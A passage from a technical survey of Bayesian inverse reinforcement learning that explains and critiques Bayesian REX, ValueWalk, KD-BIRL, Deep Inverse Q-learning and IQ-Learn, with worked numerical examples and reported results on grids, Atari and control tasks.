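$$P(\mathcal{P} \mid R) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

Here R(τ) is the undiscounted sum of the rewards of all states along τ, and β is the assumed reliability of the labels. For a given β, the probability that one trajectory is preferred depends only on the difference between the two returns. With β = 1, a trajectory whose return is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, as in the earlier example of A and B.

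The Boltzmann likelihood also depends on the values of actions the demonstrator did not take. In a Bradley-Terry comparison, both trajectories are already recorded, so the learner can evaluate a candidate reward without a planner, simulator or transition probabilities.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop version, gives another reason against keeping the Boltzmann likelihood and reusing trained agents. MCMC needs accurate likelihood ratios, but transfer methods that skip reinforcement learning give only loose bounds on a policy's performance.

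The preferences can come from a person, from watching a learner improve (later attempts count as better), or from adding noise to a policy (noisier attempts count as worse). The preferences don't have to cover every pair of trajectories. Brown and Niekum also allow ties, entering each one as two opposite preferences. A tie therefore multiplies the likelihood by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first trajectory wins. This product is largest when the two returns are equal.

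An apprentice policy still requires planning or reinforcement learning, but only once, for the reward chosen to optimise, instead of once per sample.

### Freezing the network and caching the sums

With a deep reward network, even adding up rewards takes a lot of computation. Suppose there are m trajectories of T steps each, and one pass through the network takes |R| computations. If every sample can change any weight in the network, each sample requires passing all mT states through the network again, so N samples take O(mTN|R|) computations.

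Bayesian REX therefore trains the network first, then freezes everything except the last layer. The frozen part turns a state s into a list of k numbers, the features φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = wᵀφ(s). The return of a trajectory is then

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau} w^\top \phi(s) = w^\top \sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s) = w^\top \Phi_\tau$$

The feature sum Φ_τ doesn't depend on w, so the learner computes it once per trajectory and stores it. After that, each new weight vector requires only mk multiplications, and the total computation falls to O(mT|R| + mkN).

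Based on its layer sizes, the Atari network needs roughly 5 million multiplications per state. With 100,000 samples and 12 trajectories of 2,000 steps each, the full calculation would take about 10¹⁶ multiplications. Caching reduces this to about 10¹¹, nearly all of them in the single pass over the trajectories.

A small example shows one step of the sampler. Suppose that a game has two features, enemies hit and minutes survived. The worse of two trajectories has the feature sum (1, 3) and the better one has (3, 2). With β = 1, three candidate weight vectors give:

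| Weights | Return of the worse trajectory | Return of the better trajectory | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.60 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 |

If the chain is at (0.6, 0.8) and proposes (0.8, 0.6), the likelihood ratio is 0.73/0.60 = 1.22, so with a flat prior it always accepts. If it proposes (0, 1), which rewards only survival and ranks the trajectories in the wrong order, the ratio is 0.45, so it accepts with probability 0.45. With more trajectories, the likelihood is a product with one factor per comparison.

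Using 66 preference labels, one for each pair among 12 demonstrations, Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about 5 minutes on a laptop, without its graphics processor. Each sample took about 3 milliseconds, compared with their estimate of more than 10 hours per sample for the original method. The 5 minutes don't include training the features, which they did on a separate graphics processor.

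### Where the features come from

The ranking alone could train the network. Brown and colleagues worried that features trained this way would overfit the few available preferences and miss things that matter to the true reward. They therefore combined the ranking loss of T-REX with four self-supervised tasks, which need only the recordings:

- Inverse dynamics: predict the action taken between two successive states. This encourages features that track what the agent itself is doing.
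- Forward dynamics: predict the features of later states from the current features and the actions. This requires information about short-term changes in the environment.
- Temporal distance: predict how many steps separate two states from the same demonstration, which requires a sense of long-term progress.
- Variational autoencoder: reconstruct the image from the features, so that they retain something about every part of the screen.

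The network receives four successive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels and outputs 64 features. Each task except the autoencoder applies a single layer to these features. Brown and colleagues chose this design to encourage the features to encode information that a weighted sum can use, since the final reward is a weighted sum. For most games they trained on 60,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 steps long, from the same 12 demonstrations that they later used for inference.

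Brown and colleagues also found that in the racing game Enduro, where passing a car earns a point and being passed loses one, some features rose when the agent passed other cars and others fell when cars passed it. In Space Invaders, the autoencoder's reconstructions tracked the enemy ships but seemed to omit the player's ship. They suspect that the features contained the ship's position and only the reconstruction lost it.

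### The sampler's settings

The chain moves over weight vectors of length 1. At each step it adds Gaussian noise to the current vector, rescales the result to length 1, and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th of the rest, leaving 9,750 samples. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight (0.05 for the game Seaquest).

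In 64 dimensions, noise of 0.005 per weight turns the vector by only about 2 degrees per step. Even if the chain accepted every proposal, two successive kept samples would typically differ by only about 10 degrees, so the 9,750 samples are worth far fewer independent ones. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing, meaning that the chain explores the whole posterior quickly, among their assumptions.

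Fixing the length of w removes an ambiguity, because doubling all the weights has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β. But with β fixed at 1, it also makes the width of the posterior depend partly on the scale of the features, which has nothing to do with how reliable the preferences are. In the example above, multiplying both features by ten would raise the likelihoods of the first two weight vectors to 0.98 and almost 1, and lower that of (0, 1) to 0.00005. The sampler would then hardly distinguish between rewards that get the order right and would almost never accept one that gets it wrong. Longer trajectories can have the same effect because their feature sums are larger.

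The prior allows only weight vectors that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a non-negative return. This rules out half of all directions for w, including some that might fit the ranking well. Brown and colleagues added the restriction so that the sampled rewards would work well in reinforcement learning. They describe it as a harmless shift, since adding the same amount to every return leaves the likelihood unchanged. However, a weighted sum of features has no free constant to add, so the prior excludes these directions instead of shifting their returns.

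The 12 demonstrations also limit how much the sampler can learn. The likelihood depends on w only through differences between feature sums, and 12 sums have at most 11 independent differences. The comparisons therefore leave at least 53 of the 64 dimensions of weight space unconstrained. In those dimensions, the posterior comes from the prior and the fixed length of w. A posterior should be wide where there is no evidence, so a policy that behaves unlike any of the demonstrations can have a very uncertain return.

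### Comparison with the original method on small grids

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on 100 random grids of 6 × 6 cells, where repeated planning takes little compute. Each grid had four binary features, which both methods received as input, and the true reward was a random weighted sum of these features. After sampling, each method planned with its posterior mean reward. The table shows the average policy loss for different numbers of demonstrations. Policy loss is the shortfall from the best possible performance under the true reward.

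| Data | Method | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Standard | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random walks | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random walks for both | Standard | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Optimal demonstrations for both | Standard | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
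| | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

In the first two rows, each method gets the data it was designed for. Two ranked trajectories provide only one comparison, so Bayesian REX does much worse than the standard method at first, but with ten or more trajectories it does about as well. Its trajectories are random walks, none of which shows good behaviour. They were ranked without error using the true reward, and 30 trajectories can supply up to 435 comparisons.

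When both methods receive random walks, the standard method fails because it treats them as the choices of a near-perfect planner (β was 50). For a fairer test, Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that learns from both good and bad demonstrations, which they took from the top and bottom of a ranking of 20 trajectories. The lowest loss for this version was 0.843, using the top and bottom 10%, while Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006 using the full ranking.

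Bayesian REX was at a disadvantage in the last two rows because it received only optimal demonstrations and had to generate random walks to rank below them. With two demonstrations it was nearly as good as the standard method, but its loss levelled off at 0.034. Knowing that expert behaviour beats random behaviour probably reveals little about the finer trade-offs between features. Brown and colleagues conclude that the standard method is the natural choice when there are a few near-optimal demonstrations without rankings and planning takes little computation.

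These experiments evaluate only the policy for the mean reward. They don't test whether the posteriors have the right width.

### Rankings and actions lead to different posteriors

Bayesian REX samples from a different posterior than PolicyWalk does, because it uses different data and a different likelihood. The two posteriors would generally differ even with perfect features and an infinitely long chain.

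Actions and rankings each contain information that the other lacks. If the learner knows the map, a driver's choice of road is also evidence about the roads not taken, whereas to get that evidence from a ranking, the learner would need a recorded trip along each one. But with a ranking, the learner can also use a bad trip, which an action-based method with a high β would treat as a good one.

Ranked trajectories also leave different ambiguities about the reward. Adding a positive constant to the reward of every state doesn't change an agent's choices in an environment that never ends, or the ranking of trajectories of equal length. But it raises the return of a long trajectory more than that of a short one. Better players of Atari games often survive longer, so a ranking can support a reward for staying alive even if the true reward is for something else.

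*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a stronger counterexample for T-REX in a one-step decision problem with a finite set of ranked data. Under every reward that maximises T-REX's likelihood, the truly optimal behaviour scores at least 1 below the best behaviour under that reward. Bayesian REX uses the same type of likelihood, so with a flat prior over the same rewards, its posterior density would be highest at exactly these misleading rewards, although it would also give some probability to others.

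The Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for human judges. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that the model typically assumes people respond only to which trajectory has the higher reward, and doesn't account for what they pay attention to. In that paper's method, a robot gives each question its own β, based on which features it expects the person to consider. The robot represents the posterior over reward weights with a set of samples and uses them to choose the most informative next question.

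### Scores on five Atari games

For the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and ranked them by the true game score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the learner. After sampling from the posterior, they trained new agents for 50 million frames on the mean reward and on the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the one with the highest posterior density. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which reward, so the table below gives the lower and the higher of the two. Each score is an average over 30 games. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) can't use rankings, so it received 10 demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

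| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, lower | Bayesian REX, higher | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 135 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 606 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 961 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Agents trained on either reward beat the best demonstration in all five games, although the lower-scoring agent in Seaquest did so by only 1%. In Breakout, both agents scored about 12 times as much as the best demonstration. The posterior therefore contains rewards that remain useful for behaviour well beyond what was demonstrated.

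The comparison with T-REX is closer. Brown and colleagues report that Bayesian REX beats T-REX in three of five games, but in Space Invaders only the higher of its two scores does so, and the lead of 86 points is smaller than the standard error of about 88. T-REX also passes its rewards through a sigmoid function before reinforcement learning, while Bayesian REX performed better without this step, so some of the difference in scores may have little to do with Bayesian inference. In Enduro, two rewards from the same posterior led to scores of 135 and 488, and someone without access to the game score would not know which reward to prefer.

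Brown and colleagues also repeated the procedure with features trained in other ways. Each cell in the next table lists the scores for the two rewards, with the lower score first.

| Game | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,817–4,276 | 144–180 | 5,505–5,870 |
| Breakout | 390–410 | 360–367 | 391–393 |
| Enduro | 473–479 | 0 | 135–488 |
| Seaquest | 671–675 | 674–683 | 606–735 |
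| Space Invaders | 1,395–1,482 | 391–396 | 961–1,119 |

Self-supervised features alone failed completely in Enduro and scored below the best demonstration in Beam Rider and Space Invaders. In these games, the features evidently captured what was on the screen, but did not make the reward easy to express as a weighted sum. Combining self-supervised training with the ranking loss gave the best result in three games, if one takes the higher score each time, but in Space Invaders the ranking loss alone scored more than 350 points higher. The demonstrations and the sampling method stayed the same, so these large differences come from the features.

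### What frozen features leave out

Bayesian REX computes a distribution over the last layer's weights and treats the features as certain. If the network maps two different states to the same 64 numbers, every sampled reward function gives them the same value. The posterior then contains no uncertainty about the difference in their rewards, even if their true rewards differ. Collecting more rankings can't fix this while the features stay frozen. Brown and colleagues assume good features and leave detecting missing relevant features to future work.

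Another problem is that the ranking loss fits the features to the same preferences that the sampler later treats as new evidence about the weights. Features that fit the ranking by chance make some weight vectors look better supported than they are, which can make the posterior too narrow.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) show in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* that the outcome can depend strongly on the choice of features. They asked 42 people to rank videos, sounds and head movements that a small home robot could use as signals. They then used Bayesian inference to estimate each person's linear reward weights, with features from seven sources, including untrained networks, pretrained networks and autoencoders. Their own method learned features from which signals an earlier group of 25 people chose to try out and which they ignored.

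Dennler and colleagues measured how quickly the direction of the sampled weights aligned with that of the person's true weights, which they took from the signal the person liked best. Perfect alignment would score 1. For videos with 128 features, an autoencoder scored 0.007, a large pretrained network 0.035, and their method combined with an autoencoder 0.275. Versions of their method came first in 13 of 15 settings. Each feature space has different true weights, so these scores don't compare the same vectors, but the differences are large given that the rankings and the kind of inference were the same.

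One response is to extend the distribution to the earlier layers, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does with a method called PreferenceEKF. The method first trains the reward network briefly, records how the weights move, and uses these movements to extract 200 directions in the space of all the network's weights. It then maintains a Gaussian distribution over positions along these directions. An extended Kalman filter updates the Gaussian after each new preference, using a linear approximation of the Bradley-Terry model near the current mean. Because the directions involve every layer, samples can differ in their features as well as in their final-layer weights.

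Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with MCMC over the last layer, for which they cite Bayesian REX, on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. PreferenceEKF predicted unseen preferences slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), and the two methods had the lowest calibration errors of the five tested. They differed mainly in speed. A run in which the learner chose its own questions took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 780 minutes with last-layer MCMC, which had to run a new chain after every answer. The 5 minutes for Bayesian REX covered only a single chain on a fixed set of preferences.

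This result suggests that ignoring uncertainty about the features may do little harm when new trajectories resemble the old ones. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the result doesn't show what happens with unfamiliar behaviour. Agents trained on the rewards from all five methods performed similarly, so better predictions of preferences did not lead to better policies. For tasks with images, Zhou and Biyik themselves froze the image network and applied their filter only to the layers after it.

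Work on language models often divides the network the same way. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists several methods that take features from a pretrained language model and estimate uncertainty only for a linear last layer or a small add-on. In its comparison of such methods, the language model's size and starting weights affected the results most, which again suggests that the features matter more than the treatment of the last layer.

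In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) also define the reward as a weighted sum, but they make both the weights and the features of each response random and non-negative. They use variational inference to fit both distributions to human preferences. The reward of a single response can therefore vary even if the weights are fixed, because its features are uncertain. Duan and colleagues intend the feature distribution to capture randomness in people's judgements. However, a single trained language model produces that distribution, so any characteristic the model fails to represent is missing from every sample.

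## Can one sample Q-values and compute the rewards from them?

Bayesian REX avoids planning by learning from rankings, but many datasets contain only demonstrations. ValueWalk, the sampler by Bajgar and colleagues, learns from demonstrations with the usual Boltzmann likelihood. It needs no planner because it proposes Q-values and computes the rewards that would produce them, whereas PolicyWalk has to find the optimal Q-values for each reward it proposes.

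### The inverse Bellman operator at work

Finding optimal Q-values from rewards is slow because each Q-value depends on others that are also unknown. In the opposite direction, all the Q-values are given, and the inverse Bellman operator finds each reward with one subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose γ = 0.9 and Q(s,a) = 6. If the action leads to a state whose two actions have Q-values of 5 and 2, the reward is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. If it leads instead to a state with Q-values of 3 and 4, the reward is 6 − 0.9 × 4 = 2.4. The second state is worth less, so more of the 6 has to come from the immediate reward. If the action leads to each state with equal probability, the best next value averages 4.5 and the reward is 1.95.

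Converting a whole table this way takes about as much computation as a single pass of value iteration, whereas planning takes many such passes.

The conversion works for any table of numbers Q. Q and the resulting R satisfy the Bellman equation, which has only one solution for a given reward, so Q must be the table of optimal Q-values for R. A sampler can therefore propose any Q-values without first checking that some reward could produce them.

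### One step of the tabular algorithm

With a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, ValueWalk evaluates a proposal as follows:

1. Propose a new table of Q-values, written as one long vector Q.
2. Find the best action in each state under Q. Build a matrix P whose entry for the pairs (s,a) and (s',a') is p(s'|s,a) if a' is the best action in s', and zero otherwise.
3. Compute the rewards, R = (I − γP)Q, where I is the identity matrix. This is the inverse Bellman operator applied to all state-action pairs at once.
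4. Evaluate the prior density of R and multiply it by the determinant of I − γP.
5. Evaluate the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations directly from Q.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5 to get the unnormalised posterior density, and use it to accept or reject Q and R together.

The accepted values of R are the reward samples. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the chain can sample them along with the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues give a version that adds a prior over the transition probabilities and includes the observed transitions in the likelihood.

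### Why the determinant appears

The prior is a density over rewards, but the chain samples Q-values. Equal volumes of Q-space can correspond to different volumes of reward space, and the Jacobian determinant corrects for this.

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions: "stay" returns the agent to the same state, and "leave" ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, if staying is the better action, its reward is Q(stay) − 0.9 × Q(stay), which is a tenth of Q(stay). Changing Q(stay) by 1 then changes the reward by 0.1, and the determinant is 0.1. If leaving is better, the reward for staying is Q(stay) − 0.9 × Q(leave). Changing Q(stay) by 1 then changes the reward by 1, and the determinant is 1.

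Suppose the two rewards have independent standard normal priors. By symmetry, staying is optimal with probability 50%. Without the determinant, the chain would give ten times too much weight to the Q-values for which staying is optimal, raising this probability to 91%.

This example works through one full step of the algorithm in the same environment. The demonstrator has chosen to stay once, β is 1, and the sampler proposes a move between two tables of Q-values. The prior densities are given relative to their maximum.

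| | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Q(stay), Q(leave) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| R(stay), R(leave) | 0.2, 1 | −0.8, 2 |
| Prior density of R | 0.595 | 0.098 |
| Determinant | 0.1 | 1 |
| Likelihood of staying | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Product | 0.043 | 0.026 |

With symmetric proposals, the chain accepts the move with probability 0.026/0.043, or about 0.61. Without the determinant, it would do so with probability 0.06.

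The determinant depends on Q only through the best action in each state, so the sampler can store it and recompute it only when one of those actions changes. Bajgar and colleagues report that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, but the example above shows that this isn't true in general. Omitting it matters most when the plausible policies differ in how long they keep the agent in the same few states.

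### What Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gains from the gradient

Steps 2 to 5 contain no planning loop, so the sampler can differentiate the posterior density with respect to the Q-values. The only difficulty is the choice of the best action, which changes abruptly when another action's Q-value becomes the highest. Bajgar and colleagues therefore replace this choice with a softmax-weighted average, which strongly favours the highest Q-value. With a softmax coefficient of 3, the next-state values 3 and 4 average to 3.95 instead of 4, and the reward in the earlier example becomes 2.44 instead of 2.40. With these soft weights, the determinant of I − γP is also only approximately right, because it leaves out how the weights change with Q.

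Mukherjee and Vats (2026), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, use a ball in a frictionless bowl to explain how Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient. The ball's position is the current sample, and the bowl's height at that position is minus the log of the density, so probable values lie near the bottom. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and proposes its final position as the next sample. Because the ball's total energy stays constant, the proposal would always be accepted if the path were computed exactly. A computer approximates the path in small steps, and the acceptance test corrects for the resulting small errors.

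Each of these small steps needs a new gradient, so a single proposal may require evaluating the density dozens of times. This would be very slow if each evaluation involved solving a planning problem, but in ValueWalk an evaluation takes little more than matrix multiplication.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's advantage over random proposals grows with the number of unknowns D. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) cites a result that, for a distribution with D independent and identical components, the step size must shrink in proportion to D^(−1/2) for random proposals, but only to D^(−1/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Because many small random steps cancel out, the number needed to reach a nearly independent point grows with the inverse square of the step size, as *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) notes. Going from 9 unknowns to 144 therefore multiplies the number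 of random steps by about 16, but the number of Hamiltonian steps by only about 2.

These figures assume a posterior with a single peak. *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk on multimodal densities?* (Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith, 2018) proves that the two methods converge at the same rate for one class of distributions with several well-separated peaks, because the gradient near one peak contains no information about where the others are. If reward posteriors typically have several peaks, as Ramachandran and Amir expect, ValueWalk can miss some of them just as PolicyWalk can.

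### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Bajgar and colleagues prove that the tabular algorithm targets the reward posterior. Their theorem states that if the chain of Q-values satisfies detailed balance with respect to the posterior over Q-values, the matching chain of rewards satisfies it with respect to the reward posterior. Detailed balance means that in the long run, a chain moves from any value to any other as often as it moves back. In the proof, the determinants that convert densities between the two spaces cancel. If the chain can also reach every part of the distribution, the reward samples eventually follow the reward posterior wherever the chain started.

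The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. To check whether a practical number of samples is enough, Bajgar and colleagues ran ValueWalk and PolicyWalk on a 3 × 3 grid with a goal worth 10 in one corner and an unsafe cell worth −30 next to it. Both methods used the same 50 demonstrated steps and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 for each cell's reward. ValueWalk drew 1,000 samples and PolicyWalk a million, because PolicyWalk's successive samples are much more similar to each other. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, found no significant difference between the methods for any of the nine cells (all p-values above 0.2). The test compares one cell at a time, so it can't detect differences in how rewards vary together across cells.

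Such dependence can be strong. In ValueWalk's samples, the reward at the goal is sometimes negative, but only when rewards elsewhere are negative too. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the demonstrator may have gone there to escape negative rewards elsewhere rather than to collect a positive one.

### Time per effective sample

Bajgar and colleagues measured how many seconds each method needs per effective sample on three grids. To separate the benefit of sampling Q-values from that of using gradients, they also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This version still plans for every proposed reward, but it computes gradients by treating the optimal policy as fixed, which is valid almost everywhere because a small change in the rewards usually leaves that policy unchanged.

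| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk, the original sampler. It takes 0.77 seconds per effective sample, so a thousand take 13 minutes, compared with almost three days for PolicyWalk. Adding gradients to PolicyWalk makes it about 13 times as fast, and switching to Q-values makes it another 24 times as fast. On the smallest grid, ValueWalk is four times as fast as PolicyWalk, and nearly all of that gain comes from avoiding planning rather than from gradients. ValueWalk's time per effective sample barely rises between 36 and 144 states, but it will probably rise more on much larger grids, since the matrix P has an entry for every pair of unknowns.

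In these tests the rewards depended only on the state, so Bajgar and colleagues sampled one value V(s) per state instead of one Q-value per action. The number of sampled values has to match the number of unknown rewards, which makes ValueWalk awkward when the prior ties many rewards together. If a grid has 100 cells but only three unknown rewards, for mud, water and lava, then almost every table of 100 values implies rewards that the prior doesn't allow. In their later work on active learning, they used ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward, but went back to PolicyWalk for the environment with a structured reward.

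### Replacing the table with a network

When states are continuous, Q-values can't be stored in a table, so ValueWalk uses a neural network for the Q-function, and the chain proposes new weights θ for it. The likelihood is still computed directly from the network's Q-values. To evaluate the prior, the sampler computes the implied rewards at a chosen set of states and actions, then calculates their joint density under a Gaussian process. This version lacks several properties of the tabular algorithm.

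The network can represent only some Q-functions. If the true one is not among them, no amount of sampling will find it.

The sampler also evaluates the prior only at the chosen points. Elsewhere, the network can imply rewards that are extremely unlikely under the prior, and the density won't reflect this. To get a reward distribution over the whole state space, Bajgar and colleagues suggest fitting another Gaussian process to the sampled rewards.

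Computing a reward requires the expected value of the next state. With a simulator, the sampler can average over many possible next states. With only recorded trajectories, it uses the single next state that followed. Suppose Q(s,a) = 6 and γ = 0.9, and the action is equally likely to lead to a state whose best Q-value is 10 or one whose best Q-value is 0. The correct reward is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, but a single observed transition gives either −3 or 6. Bajgar and colleagues, whose QVIRL method can also use this single-transition estimate, call it crude but note that it is exact in deterministic environments and that many transitions from similar states partly make up for the error.

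The continuous algorithm also has no determinant. If a network has 900 weights and the prior is evaluated at 200 points, the matrix of derivatives would have 200 rows and 900 columns, and only square matrices have determinants. The sampler multiplies the prior density of the rewards by the likelihood and treats the result as a density over weights. A reward function that many weight settings can produce therefore gets more probability than the prior assigns to it, and changing the network's architecture can change the reward distribution even if the prior and the data stay the same.

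Bajgar and colleagues write that ValueWalk, given enough computation, produces samples from the "true posterior". This is justified for the tabular algorithm if the transition probabilities are known or sampled alongside the Q-values, the algorithm uses the exact maximum and the determinant, and the chain has run long enough to explore every peak. Even then, the posterior is "true" only relative to the assumed prior and demonstrator model. With a network, the samples approximate a posterior over the network's weights, and more computation would not remove the differences described above. ValueWalk is later used as a reference for judging other methods on small grids, where the tabular algorithm applies.

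### Results and cost on control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues tested the continuous version of ValueWalk on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, the three control tasks from the AVRIL paper, using the same pool of demonstrations as that paper. ValueWalk received between 1 and 15 trajectories and had no access to the environment during learning. Its apprentice policy takes the action with the highest median Q-value across the posterior samples. They repeated each experiment with five different sets of demonstrations.

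With 15 trajectories, ValueWalk and AVRIL both performed close to the demonstrator's level, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that this is because ValueWalk keeps a distribution over Q-functions, while AVRIL uses only one. To support this, they measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in 100 held-out trajectories. With more training trajectories, ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more confident. AVRIL's accuracy improved consistently only on LunarLander, where it started very low. With a single trajectory, its average log probability for the demonstrator's action there was about −10, equivalent to a probability of about 0.00005. AVRIL's predictions also tended to become less confident with more data, which suggests that it overfit when it had little data.

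The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The two methods used different priors, and the performance figures for AVRIL came from its original paper rather than from new runs. ValueWalk also used smaller networks, with one hidden layer of 8 units for CartPole, one of 16 for Acrobot and two of 24 for LunarLander, while AVRIL used two layers of 64. Network size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since AVRIL did no better, and usually did worse, when Bajgar and colleagues gave it networks of ValueWalk's size.

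The small networks keep the number of unknowns manageable. With one output per action, the LunarLander network has about 900 weights. Even so, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours per run, with 5,000 samples for the two easier tasks and 10,000 for LunarLander, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. Almost all of ValueWalk's computing time goes to learning, since choosing an action takes less than a millisecond once it has its samples. But networks that process images often have over a million weights, and Bajgar and colleagues themselves say in the QVIRL paper that ValueWalk has trouble with high-dimensional problems because it still relies on MCMC.

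### Planning before the sampling starts

Kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) introduce in *KD-BIRL*, samples rewards directly but still avoids planning inside the loop. It requires a set of training tasks for which the learner has demonstrations and also knows the reward. In medicine, for example, clinical notes may record what a treatment was meant to achieve. The method uses these tasks to estimate how likely a demonstrated state and action are under a new candidate reward R:

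$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\, K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}$$

Here j runs over the training examples, and K and K' are kernels, functions that are large when their two arguments are close. The formula is a weighted average in which training tasks with rewards similar to R get the most weight. Suppose there are two training tasks, one with a reward close to the candidate and a weight of 0.8, and the other with a reward further away and a weight of 0.2. If the estimated density of the demonstrated state and action is 0.9 in the first task and 0.1 in the second, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

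The formula contains no Q-values, so drawing a sample requires no planning. The planning is done beforehand, because the training data must show good behaviour under each training reward. In their simulations, Mandyam and colleagues trained an optimal policy for each of these rewards and recorded its behaviour. The number of planning problems then depends on the number of training rewards rather than the number of posterior samples.

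They prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that lead to the same behaviour as the true one if the amount of data from both the training tasks and the new task grows without limit and the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards well enough. In their experiments, the training tasks had only two to four different rewards, which is far from covering the space. For rewards between these, the method assumes that similar rewards lead to similar behaviour. But a small change in the reward can switch the optimal route, and two rewards that differ by potential shaping can be far apart and still lead to identical behaviour.

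Kernel density estimates also get worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the posterior mean led an agent to the correct corner but was wrong in some other cells. Mandyam and colleagues therefore switched to rewards that are weighted sums of a few features. For a simulated sepsis treatment task, they used an autoencoder to compress 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps from the new task, policies for the sampled rewards came closer to the best possible return than AVRIL's did. Some of this advantage comes from the data in the training tasks. AVRIL could use that data only through the mean and variance of its prior, and in one version not at all.

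### The same subtraction for a single Q-function

Computing rewards from Q-values is an older idea than ValueWalk. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's action probabilities determine the differences between Q-values. With β = 1, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) equals log π(a|s) − log π(b|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. If the Q-values of the next states are known, one can find the rewards in s by solving a small system of linear equations. In an environment without loops, the algorithm can start at the final states and work backwards, visiting each state once. The equations still hold if one adds the same number to the rewards of all actions in a state, so the solution is one of many that explain the behaviour, although Kalweit and colleagues describe it as the true reward.

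IQ-Learn, by Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), uses a soft version of the inverse Bellman operator:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\right]$$

The log of the summed exponentials is always larger than the maximum, so the rewards are smaller. In the first example, where Q(s,a) = 6, the next-state values 5 and 2 give a reward of 1.46 instead of 1.5, and the values 3 and 4 give 2.12 instead of 2.4. The formula assumes a demonstrator who values keeping its own choices random and expects to go on choosing randomly, whereas the Q-values in ValueWalk's likelihood assume perfect choices after the current one.

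Like the ordinary operator, the soft one matches each Q-function with exactly one reward. Garg and colleagues use this to turn a search over rewards and policies into a search over Q-functions alone. In one offline version, the method minimises the following average over the recorded transitions, where V(s) is the log of the summed exponentials in state s and α sets the strength of the penalty:

$$-\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big) + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

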